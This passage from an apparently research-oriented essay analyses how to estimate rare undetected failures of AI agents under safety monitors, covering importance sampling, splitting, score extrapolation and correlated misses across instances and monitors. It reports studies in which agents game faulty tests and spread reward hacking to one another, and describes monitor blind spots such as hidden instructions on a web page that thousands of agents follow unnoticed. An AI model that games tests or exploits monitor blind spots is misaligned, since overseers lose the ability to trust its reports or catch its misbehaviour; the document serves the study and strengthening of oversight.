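Importance sampling gives the correct rate on average, provided the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. A single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose that the original model also gives a third type of harmful answer, type C, with probability 9 × 10^−4, and that steering reduces this probability to 10^−5. This could happen if steering replaces subtle harm with blatant harm. The true rate of harmful answers is now 10^−3. But 500 answers from the unsafe version contain no type C answer 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is then about 10^−4, ten times too low. In the remaining 0.5% of tests, one type C answer with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 18%. These rare high estimates make the average correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure, with no sign in the sample that it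 is wrong.

Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but less like those the original model would give. Angell and colleagues found that this mismatch increases the variance of the estimate, and they search for a setting that balances the two effects. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such samplers work in general. They generated a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and chose 21 tasks with known rates between 10^−5 and 10^−1. Each task concerned something a simple text search can find, such as profanity or a word repeated three times. A good sampler would produce the behaviour often, represent its different forms in the right proportions, and take few resources to build. No method did all three. Writing system prompts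 that encourage the behaviour took few resources but gave unrepresentative examples. Steering produced the behaviour in fewer than 10% of answers on 9 of the 21 tasks. It worked for profanity at every rate tested and never for mentions of goblins, so success depended more on the kind of behaviour than on its rarity. Refusal, which Angell and colleagues steered, may be an easy case.

When Xun and colleagues used the samplers to estimate rates from 960 draws, the best prompt-based methods were off by an average factor of about 20 to 90. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour reduced this to about four, but took roughly four million runs of the model, about three million of them to find the examples. Three million direct draws would have given a better estimate, because even at the lowest rate in the benchmark they would contain around 30 occurrences, enough to estimate the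 rate to within about 20% by counting.

A sampler needs about *e*^*D*/*s* draws for a reliable estimate, where *s* is the share of its answers that show the behaviour and *D* measures how poorly those answers cover the original model's harmful answers. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities for the original's harmful answers. The samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by this formula had a median error of about 7%, while most of the others underestimated the rate. Xun and colleagues could calculate *D* only because they already had genuine examples of the behaviour from their billion answers. A developer who needs importance sampling because the behaviour is rare does not have those examples.

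The formula also suggests that the method will work less well for agents, because *D* adds up over the length of a text. If the two versions differ by 0.01 per token, the number of draws rises by a factor of 1.6 for a 50-token answer and by about 22,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Letting the original model take over early limits this growth, but it only helps if the first few words determine whether the model misbehaves, and an agent that works for hours can start misbehaving much later. Angell and colleagues describe extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations, but their experiments used single answers from models that do not reason first.

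### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another technique, multilevel splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a measure of how close each case is to the event. A tester draws a sample, keeps the closest tenth, varies those cases to produce new ones that are at least as close, and repeats. If the event occurs after five rounds, its probability is about 0.1^5, or 10^−5.

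In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting to estimate the probabilities of outputs from transformers with one to four layers. These probabilities were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Some competing methods found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. Splitting was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, a method that tended to overestimate could do better, so the best choice depends on what the estimate is for.

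Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 queries. They had to define an artificial distribution of prompts, assembled from a smaller model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

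Xun and colleagues point out that most misbehaviour, unlike the length of an answer, is not easy to measure in degrees, since an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't. A monitor's suspicion score does come in degrees, so splitting may be better suited to finding the monitor's misses than to finding misbehaviour.

### From misbehaviour to misses

These experiments measure how often a model does something, which corresponds to the bad-episode rate *b* or a per-query version of it. They do not measure the miss rate *m*. Without an estimate of *m*, an upper bound on *b* is also the best available upper bound on the undetected failure rate *p*, as if there were no monitor. Like direct tests of *b*, these experiments don't count harm that the judge overlooks.

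Importance sampling could in principle estimate *p*. A developer would set *h* to 1 only when an answer is harmful and the monitor misses it, then divide the result by *b* to get *m*. In the two-type example, suppose the monitor reviews the 200 harmful answers and misses ten of type B. The raw miss rate is 5%, but the missed answers have a combined weight of 0.001, out of 0.05 for all 200, so the weighted estimate is 2%. If the ten misses were type A, the weighted estimate would be 8%. When a monitor is tested on a model made to misbehave, the raw miss rate can therefore be too high or too low.

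But steering toward harm makes harmful episodes common without making the monitor's misses common among them. If the monitor caught all 200 harmful answers, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 1.5%, even before accounting for the weights. To measure a rate of one in a million efficiently, the developer would need a sampler that produces harmful episodes *the monitor misses*, in roughly the same proportions as the original model does. The developer would also need a judge that recognises harm that the monitor misses.

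A developer could instead oversample the kinds of test case that cause misses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this for arithmetic problems built from templates. Failures were highly concentrated. For one model and template, 82% of them involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused failures, sampled those values more often and reweighted the results, which took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. A developer could build positive cases from templates too, varying the tool, the task and the type of harm. However, the method requires observed failures. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few, and the method would not work for a monitor that has not yet missed anything.

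A developer can also use the monitor's own score to guide sampling, labeling more of the cases just below the threshold, where misses seem likely, and fewer of those that score near zero. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a text classifier with 95% recall, for which sampling evenly across score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. That is useful at a 5% miss rate, but relying on scores is a weakness when the rate is much smaller. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that one earlier method treats a classifier's scores as the true probabilities that cases are positive. This kind of sampling will almost never select a bad episode that the monitor confidently scores near zero.

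### Extrapolating a monitor's verdicts and scores

Jones and colleagues' method can be adapted to monitors fairly directly. Positive test cases replace the queries, and the probability that the monitor calls a given case harmless replaces the elicitation probability. If the monitor answers with a single word, a developer with access to its output probabilities can get this probability in one pass, without a substitute like the fixed sentence. A monitor that reasons before it answers would have to review each case many times. The developer could then fit a line to the ten cases the monitor is most likely to miss and forecast the highest miss probability among a million cases. The average miss probability over all cases, including the forecast ones, would estimate *m*.

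We could also extrapolate the scores directly. The closest published work is *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026), which aims to build a classifier that misses far fewer than one in *N* positive cases after seeing only *N* of them. Its method sets the threshold beyond the most extreme score among the known positives, adding a safety margin estimated from roughly the √*N* most extreme scores.

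Suppose a monitor scores episodes from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious ones, and a developer has 10,000 positive cases. The lowest 100 scores are all below 60, by an average of 4 points. If the tail is exponential, the share of positive cases that score more than *y* points below 60 is

0.01 × *e*^(−*y*/4)

At a threshold of 30, the estimated miss rate is 5.5 × 10^−6, about 50 times lower than the upper bound from the rule of three for 10,000 positive cases with no misses. To reach the strictest target in the running example, 2.75 × 10^−7, the developer would set the threshold at 18 and accept more false alarms. Estimating the miss rate this way would require 10,000 positive cases, instead of the 11 million required under the rule of three.

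The average of 4 points comes from only 100 scores, so its standard error is about 10%. If the true average were 4.8, the miss rate at a threshold of 18 would be nearly six times the target. The assumption about the tail is a larger problem. Gruffaz and colleagues assume that cases are independent and that the tail is light, meaning that extreme scores become rare quickly. If the tail is heavy, the margin can become so large that the classifier flags almost everything. Their guarantee also requires the tail to approach its theoretical shape quickly, and some common distributions do not. They call their analysis "an optimistic scenario".

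Even a well-behaved tail of monitor scores could be misleading. Suppose one positive case in 20,000 involves a trick that the monitor does not recognise, so it scores these cases near zero. A set of 10,000 positive cases has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The developer would then see the same scores as before and still choose 18, but the real miss rate would be at least 5 × 10^−5, about 180 times the target. Extrapolation works if misses are more extreme versions of near misses, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that produces no near misses. Some monitors also give nearly every case the same score, as in Naagarajan and Streif's study, so there is no tail to fit.

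Gruffaz and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets, using cancer screening as the detailed example, and report that it compares favourably with existing methods. No published study appears to have checked such an extrapolation against the true miss rate of a language-model monitor. A first check could copy the design of Jones and colleagues. A researcher would run a weak, inexpensive monitor on a very large set of positive cases, use the results from 1,000 of them to forecast its misses on the rest, and compare the forecast with its actual misses. Accurate forecasts would make small tests much more informative, but only about bad episodes like those in the set.

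## Misses shared by many instances of one model

The running example's 99.3% chance of at least one miss a day assumes that episodes are independent, which is unlikely when they all involve copies of one model under one monitor.

### Why instances fail together

Every instance in a fleet runs on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. An input that makes one instance misbehave will probably make others misbehave too. The same monitor reviews all the instances, so a trick it misses in one transcript will tend to get past it in the rest. Thousands of instances may also start from the same instructions or read the same web page. When the developer updates the model or the monitor, behaviour changes across the fleet at about the same time.

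Insurers worry about shared misses because one event can produce thousands of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes among a single point of failure, an outside trigger that hits separate deployments together, and harm that arises when agents interact. Its examples of a shared weakness include jailbreaks that work on every model and malicious instructions that agents pass to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect every application built on it.

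In several real cases, one fault has had many effects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A single gap left about 10% of OpenAI's eligible Codex traffic unmonitored for months, and a single configuration error caused the four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites an older case from finance, the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms with similar rules reacted together and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

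In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the evenly balanced half of their data, the correlation between two of the same model's verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetition would add little, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

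Ignoring the correlation between a judge's repeated verdicts makes the judge look more accurate than it is. A standard statistical model that assumes independent verdicts underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's settings. When a judge gives the same wrong verdict ten times, the agreement raises such a model's estimate of the judge's accuracy.

These correlations are for repeated readings of the same text. Transcripts from different instances vary, which should lower the correlation, though perhaps not by much if they began with the same prompt. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial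 Hivemind?* (2026), a critique of an earlier related study, found that answers to the same prompt often score as similar even when they express different ideas. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar misbehaviour, so the monitors' verdicts are more relevant here than these similarity scores.

### Two fleets with the same average

Two versions of the example fleet both average 5 misses a day. In the steady fleet, misses are independent. In the blind-spot fleet, the monitor catches all 95 bad episodes on a normal day, but on one day in a thousand, agents come across something new, such as a popular web page with hidden instructions. Five thousand of them follow the instructions, and the monitor misses them all.

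Over a thousand days, each fleet has about 100,000 bad episodes and 5,000 misses, so both have a bad-episode rate *b* of one in a million and a miss rate *m* of 5%.

| | Steady fleet | Blind-spot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses a day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a clean day (no misses) | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 300 clean days in a row | effectively zero | 74% |
| Chance of at least one miss in a year | nearly 100% | 31% |
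| Chance of a day with over 1,000 misses in a year | effectively zero | 31% |

In the blind-spot fleet, the monitor misses no bad episodes on normal days and 98% of them on the exceptional day, so no single day has the overall miss rate of 5%. A developer who tested the monitor on bad episodes from any normal week would find no misses.

### How correlation changes the odds

The blind-spot fleet is an extreme case, but milder dependence also makes both days with no misses and days with many misses more likely. Suppose the steady fleet's expected number of misses is 2 on half of all days and 8 on the other half, perhaps because users give the agents harder tasks on some days. The average is still 5, but the chance of a day with no misses is now the average of e^(−2) and e^(−8), or 6.8%, ten times the 0.7% for a constant rate. The chance of more than ten misses rises from 1.4% to 9.2%.

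The rise in clean days follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. If *P* is the undetected failure rate on a given day and varies around its average *p*, then

average of (1 − *P*)^*N* ≥ (1 − *p*)^*N*

The left side is the true chance of a day with no misses, and the right side is the chance under independence. For *N* above 1, they are equal only if *P* never varies. So when episodes share a rate that varies, the chance of at least one miss is lower than the independent formula gives. The average number of misses stays the same, so days with misses must have more of them on average.

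The beta-binomial model shows how much more. Each day, instead of each test scenario, now draws its own rate *P* from a beta distribution with average *p*. A single number ρ gives the correlation between any two episodes on the same day. For small *p* and ρ, the chance of a clean day is approximately

(1 + *N*ρ)^(−*p*/ρ)

With 100 million episodes and an average of 5 misses a day, the model gives:

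| Correlation ρ | Clean day | More than 20 misses | More than 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.000008% | effectively zero |
| 10^−8 | 3.1% | 0.05% | effectively zero |
| 10^−7 | 30% | 4.7% | 0.001% |
| 10^−6 | 79% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 10^−5 | 97% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Misses are so rare that even these tiny correlations can multiply the chance of one miss given another. At ρ = 10^−7, a miss in one episode triples the chance of a miss in any other episode that day, from 0.5 to 1.5 in 10 million. The share of days with more than 20 misses rises from one in 12 million to about one in 21. No developer could rule out a correlation this small by comparing pairs of episodes. It would show up, if at all, in how much the daily number of misses varies.

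As correlation increases, the chance of more than 20 misses in a day rises and then falls. High correlation concentrates the misses in so few days that even moderately bad days become uncommon, while the worst days get much worse. The blind-spot fleet has a correlation of about 5 × 10^−5, beyond the last row.

### Which failures become more likely

Whether correlation makes a fleet less safe therefore depends on which failure the operator wants to avoid. Correlation helps if a single miss would be a disaster. In the blind-spot fleet, the chance of a miss within a year is 31% however many instances run, because it depends only on whether the blind spot opens. A fleet twice as large would be no more likely to have a miss, but would have 10,000 misses on the day the blind spot opened. The target of a 1% chance of any miss in a year would still be hard to meet, because the blind spot could open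 only about once a century.

If the operator can cope with ten misses a day but not with thousands, correlation hurts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe this case with a common-shock model. The two are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. In their model, the harm from agent *k* is

*L_k* = *a_k* × *J* + ξ_*k*

where *J* is a shock that hits every agent at once, *a_k* is how strongly it affects agent *k*, and ξ_*k* is harm particular to that agent. As the fleet grows, the individual parts average out and the shared part does not. Banks have the same problem when one recession hits all their borrowers.

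Nagaraj and Lee measure the result by expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes. The worst 1% of days in the steady fleet average about 12 misses, or 2.4 times the overall mean. In the blind-spot fleet they average 500, or 100 times the mean. If both fleets grow tenfold, the steady fleet's ratio falls to about 1.4 because independent misses even out, while the blind-spot fleet's ratio stays at 100.

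They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk and that only prevention can, for example by depending less on any single model. For irreversible harm, this relies on their assumption that review cannot stop the action in time, and they accept that their result weakens if it can. A monitor that checks actions before they happen, as Muse's Sentinel does, could stop some of them. But such a monitor with a blind spot would approve all 5,000 actions in the example.

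Correlation is most damaging when a harm needs several misses in a row. With independent misses at *m* = 5%, a five-step chain escapes detection about once in 3.2 million attempts. If the monitor's verdicts on the five steps have a correlation of 0.5, the bottom of the range that Zhang and Martinez measured on their balanced data, the chance is 1.1% under the beta-binomial model. At 100 attempted chains a day, that is about 400 undetected chains a year, compared with 0.011 if misses are independent. Verdicts on five different steps are probably less correlated than verdicts on five readings of one text, so 400 may well be too high. Even so, the protection against a multi-step harm is much weaker than in the table for independent misses.

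Correlated misses also weaken the argument that scale helps the defender. That argument relied on a monitor being very unlikely to miss ten bad episodes in a row. If misses are independent, the chance is 1 in 10 trillion, but correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 raise it to between 0.6% and 4.1%. At the upper end, the monitor is barely more likely to catch at least one of ten bad episodes than to catch a single episode.

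One advantage of clustered misses for the defender is that other people may notice them. Five wronged users a day can go unnoticed among millions of customers, but 5,000 in one day will probably overwhelm the support desk with complaints. This helps only if the victims can tell they were harmed.

### What a clean record is worth

The blind-spot fleet has a 74% chance of running for 300 days without a miss. In that time it completes 30 billion episodes. If the developer counts each episode as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10^−10 on the undetected failure rate *p*. The true rate is 5 × 10^−8, which is 500 times that bound.

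The mistake is in the number of trials. On any given day, the blind spot affects either the whole fleet or none of it, so 300 days are only 300 trials. They show with 95% confidence only that the blind spot appears on fewer than 1% of days, which still allows an average of 50 misses a day. Confirming the true rate of one day in a thousand would take 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years.

The design effect gives the same answer. At a correlation of 5 × 10^−5, a day's 100 million episodes provide as much information as about 20,000 independent ones, and 300 days provide as much as 6 million. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 5 × 10^−7 on *p*, or 50 misses a day.

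In practice, blind spots appear as the fleet meets new situations, such as new kinds of task, tools, attackers' tricks and model versions, rather than at a steady rate over time. A hundred million similar coding requests may add few new situations to those in the first hundred thousand. Counting distinct situations takes some judgement, but a developer who reports only the number of episodes leaves out the figure readers most need.

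Older work on software reliability shows how much correlated failures can raise the chance that a faulty program passes its tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. With failure rate *x*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is close to e^(−*nx*(1 − λ)) when *x* is small. Suppose a program fails once in 10,000 runs on average. If its runs are independent, it has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If λ is 0.999, so that failures come in streaks of a thousand on average, the chance is 99.7%. In the limit where λ is 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, so the program has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

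In the paper's examples, a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated is enough to make a cautious assessor's confidence eventually fall as clean results accumulate. This happens because even a good program with a small failure rate should eventually fail if the tests are independent. After enough clean results, a cautious assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the tests were too easy or that whatever checks the results cannot detect a failure.

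A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some. A few isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect failure and that failures do not all occur together. Similarly, if the people who audit a monitor's verdicts rely on the same cues as the monitor, an audit that finds no errors would show only that the auditors and the monitor agree.

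### Misbehaviour that spreads between instances

In the cases so far, the instances failed together because something acted on all of them. Instances can also influence one another, as the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack may have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such influence in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They had instructions not to cheat, for example by writing code that returns whatever answer the faulty test expects, and to report any task they could not complete.

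Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents shared a record of one another's work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who measured *b* on isolated agents would therefore have badly underestimated it for a team, even though the weights were the same.

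Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' code without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

Not all of this was copying. Only six agents in each network, far fewer than 11%, could see the planted cheat at first. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but none did when the record was empty. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated even though a planted cheater was present, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect the problem rather than the neighbours.

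One sentence in the shared instructions also had a large effect. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. An operator who adds such a sentence to a fleet's standard instructions could quickly raise *b* across the whole fleet.

The results also suggest that catching a cheat once does not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

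Models differ a great deal in how they respond to cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found, according to Vaid, that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In that study, agents trained until they cheated passed the strategy to others through code, shared memory and written plans. Even agents built on small open models could get stronger commercial models to cheat.

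Nagaraj and Lee give a threshold for such spreading. Let β be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn. In a large random network, an outbreak stays small if β is below 1. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*)

An outbreak would reach 58% of the fleet for β = 1.5 and 80% for β = 2. Dividing the fleet into ten groups that cannot communicate would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 5.8% or 8% of the fleet, but would not limit one that starts from a web page that agents in all ten groups read.

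These experiments track bad episodes but do not measure a monitor's misses. Spreading makes bad episodes cluster, but whether the misses also cluster depends on how alike the episodes look to the monitor. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the example, so a monitor might catch one version and miss another. A researcher could test whether misses cluster by running a monitor over transcripts from a similar network and checking whether a miss on one agent predicts a miss on its neighbours.

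## Misses shared by several monitors

A developer whose monitor misses 5% of bad episodes can add a second monitor and send people every episode that either one flags. (In staged review, by contrast, every stage has to flag an episode.) If the second monitor also misses 5%, and its misses are independent of the first's, the two together miss 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. The running example would go from 5 misses a day to one every four days. But two monitors can share blind spots, just as instances of one model do.

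### What a second monitor adds

Write *m_1* and *m_2* for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the monitors' misses on the same bad episodes. The share of bad episodes that both miss is

*m_1* × *m_2* + ρ × √(*m_1*(1 − *m_1*) × *m_2*(1 − *m_2*))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this exact result from the definition of correlation. One study of AI judges found an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, two monitors that each miss 5% would miss 2.1% as a pair, and the running example would have 2.1 misses a day instead of 0.25.

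The joint miss rate cannot exceed the better monitor's own miss rate, because every joint miss is also a miss by that monitor. If the second monitor is weak, the joint rate can come close to that limit. For example, if a monitor with a 5% miss rate is added to one with a 1% miss rate and the correlation between their misses is 0.39, the pair misses 0.90%, so the second monitor removes only a tenth of the first one's misses.

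When both monitors have the same miss rate *m*, the formula simplifies to

*m* × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *m*)

The part in brackets is the chance that the second monitor misses an episode that the first has already missed. As *m* becomes small, this chance approaches ρ. A second monitor therefore divides the misses by about 1/ρ, whereas an independent one would divide them by 1/*m*:

| Miss rate of each monitor | Reduction if independent | Reduction at ρ = 0.1 | Reduction at ρ = 0.39 |
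|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 6.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 10 times | 2.6 times |

The second monitor also produces false alarms. If the two monitors rarely produce the same ones, the total roughly doubles, and an operator with a fixed number of reviewers has to raise both thresholds. Suppose that halving each monitor's false alarms increases its miss rate from 5% to 8%. At a correlation of 0.39, the pair then misses 3.5%, which is still better than one monitor at 5%. But if each miss rate rises to 12%, the pair misses 5.6%, which is worse than the single monitor.

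### How correlated AI judges are

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer. On average, the models were wrong on 32% of the pairs.

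Kohli used the design effect to calculate that the panel's nine verdicts carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

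A majority vote of the panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Extra monitors can still help an operator who reviews everything that any monitor flags instead of taking a majority vote. In the main test, the best judge was wrong on 28% of the items, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. An operator could catch many of the best judge's errors by following up every dissent, but would also have to review all the false alarms that the nine judges raise.

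The formula for joint misses covers only two monitors. For more, the beta-binomial model gives an estimate, with each bad episode now having its own miss rate that applies to every monitor. The model fits Kohli's panel well: it predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on 4.7% of the items, close to the observed 5.1%. Here is what it gives for monitors that each miss 5%:

| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, at a correlation of 0.39 |
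|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 48 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 165 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 billion | 1 in 380 |

Nine correlated monitors would do about as well as two independent ones.

Kohli's correlation covers all errors, but joint misses happen only in bad episodes. Gorbett and colleagues used a design closer to monitoring. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which corresponds to two monitors passing the same bad episode. They read each model's judgement both from its answer and from probes on its activations.

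Choosing monitors from different model families did not consistently reduce the misses they shared. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

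The effect is small partly because these readers made many errors. Their error rates averaged around 20%, so two models would often err together by chance even if their errors were uncorrelated. For monitors that miss 1%, nearly all joint misses would come from the correlation. Lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would be worthwhile because it would prevent about a quarter of those misses, but independence would prevent almost all of them.

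Reading the models' activations with probes helped more. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted equally many claims, and found that pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall, and those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. The joint rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

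Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a shared error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one. A developer could try the same method with monitors by asking each one, in separate questions, whether an agent broke its instructions and whether it followed them.

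### Whether better models share more mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that the problem grows as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions, measuring how much their mistakes overlapped after correcting for accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' written answers. After adjusting for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, which is a reason not to build a monitor on the same model as the agent it reviews.

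Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models even after controlling for those factors. Two monitors that both pass a bad episode always give the same wrong answer, so what matters for them is how often they are wrong together. The 60% figure doesn't measure that, so it can't be used as a value for ρ.

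In one study of programming, however, stronger models failed more independently of each other than weak ones did. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and checked whether the programs failed the same tests (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). On a scale where 0 means independence, a pair of the better models scored 0.80 and a pair of weak ones scored 2.40. The stronger models avoided the simple errors that weak models have in common. Programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

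The average overlap score in that study rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. If monitors behaved the same way, they would agree most on the hard episodes they are most likely to miss. But the score also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. That difference alone would raise the score by about half, so most of the increase may not be due to difficulty.

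All these results come from tasks such as answering questions, judging claims and writing short programs, and the judges' error rates were often 20% or more. None of the studies measured how often two monitors miss the same bad episode in real agent transcripts, let alone at miss rates of one in a thousand or lower. At such low rates, the correlation between monitors' misses could be higher if only strange cases that fool every model remain, or lower if the remaining misses are mostly random slips.

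A developer can estimate the correlation ρ fairly easily by running the second monitor on episodes that the first is known to have missed. If the second misses 20 out of 50, ρ is roughly 0.4. Showing that ρ is very low is much harder. By the rule of three, to show that the second monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of the episodes the first misses, a developer would need about 3,000 known misses by the first, and the second would have to catch them all. The better the first monitor is, the longer it takes to collect that many misses.

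### What engineers learned from redundant systems

Butler and Finelli cited an experiment from the 1980s in which separately written programs often failed together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

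Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Instead of the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs in different languages and from different agents made this mistake, and many of them failed on exactly the same inputs.

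Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting is much better at removing faults unique to one program than faults that several programs share.

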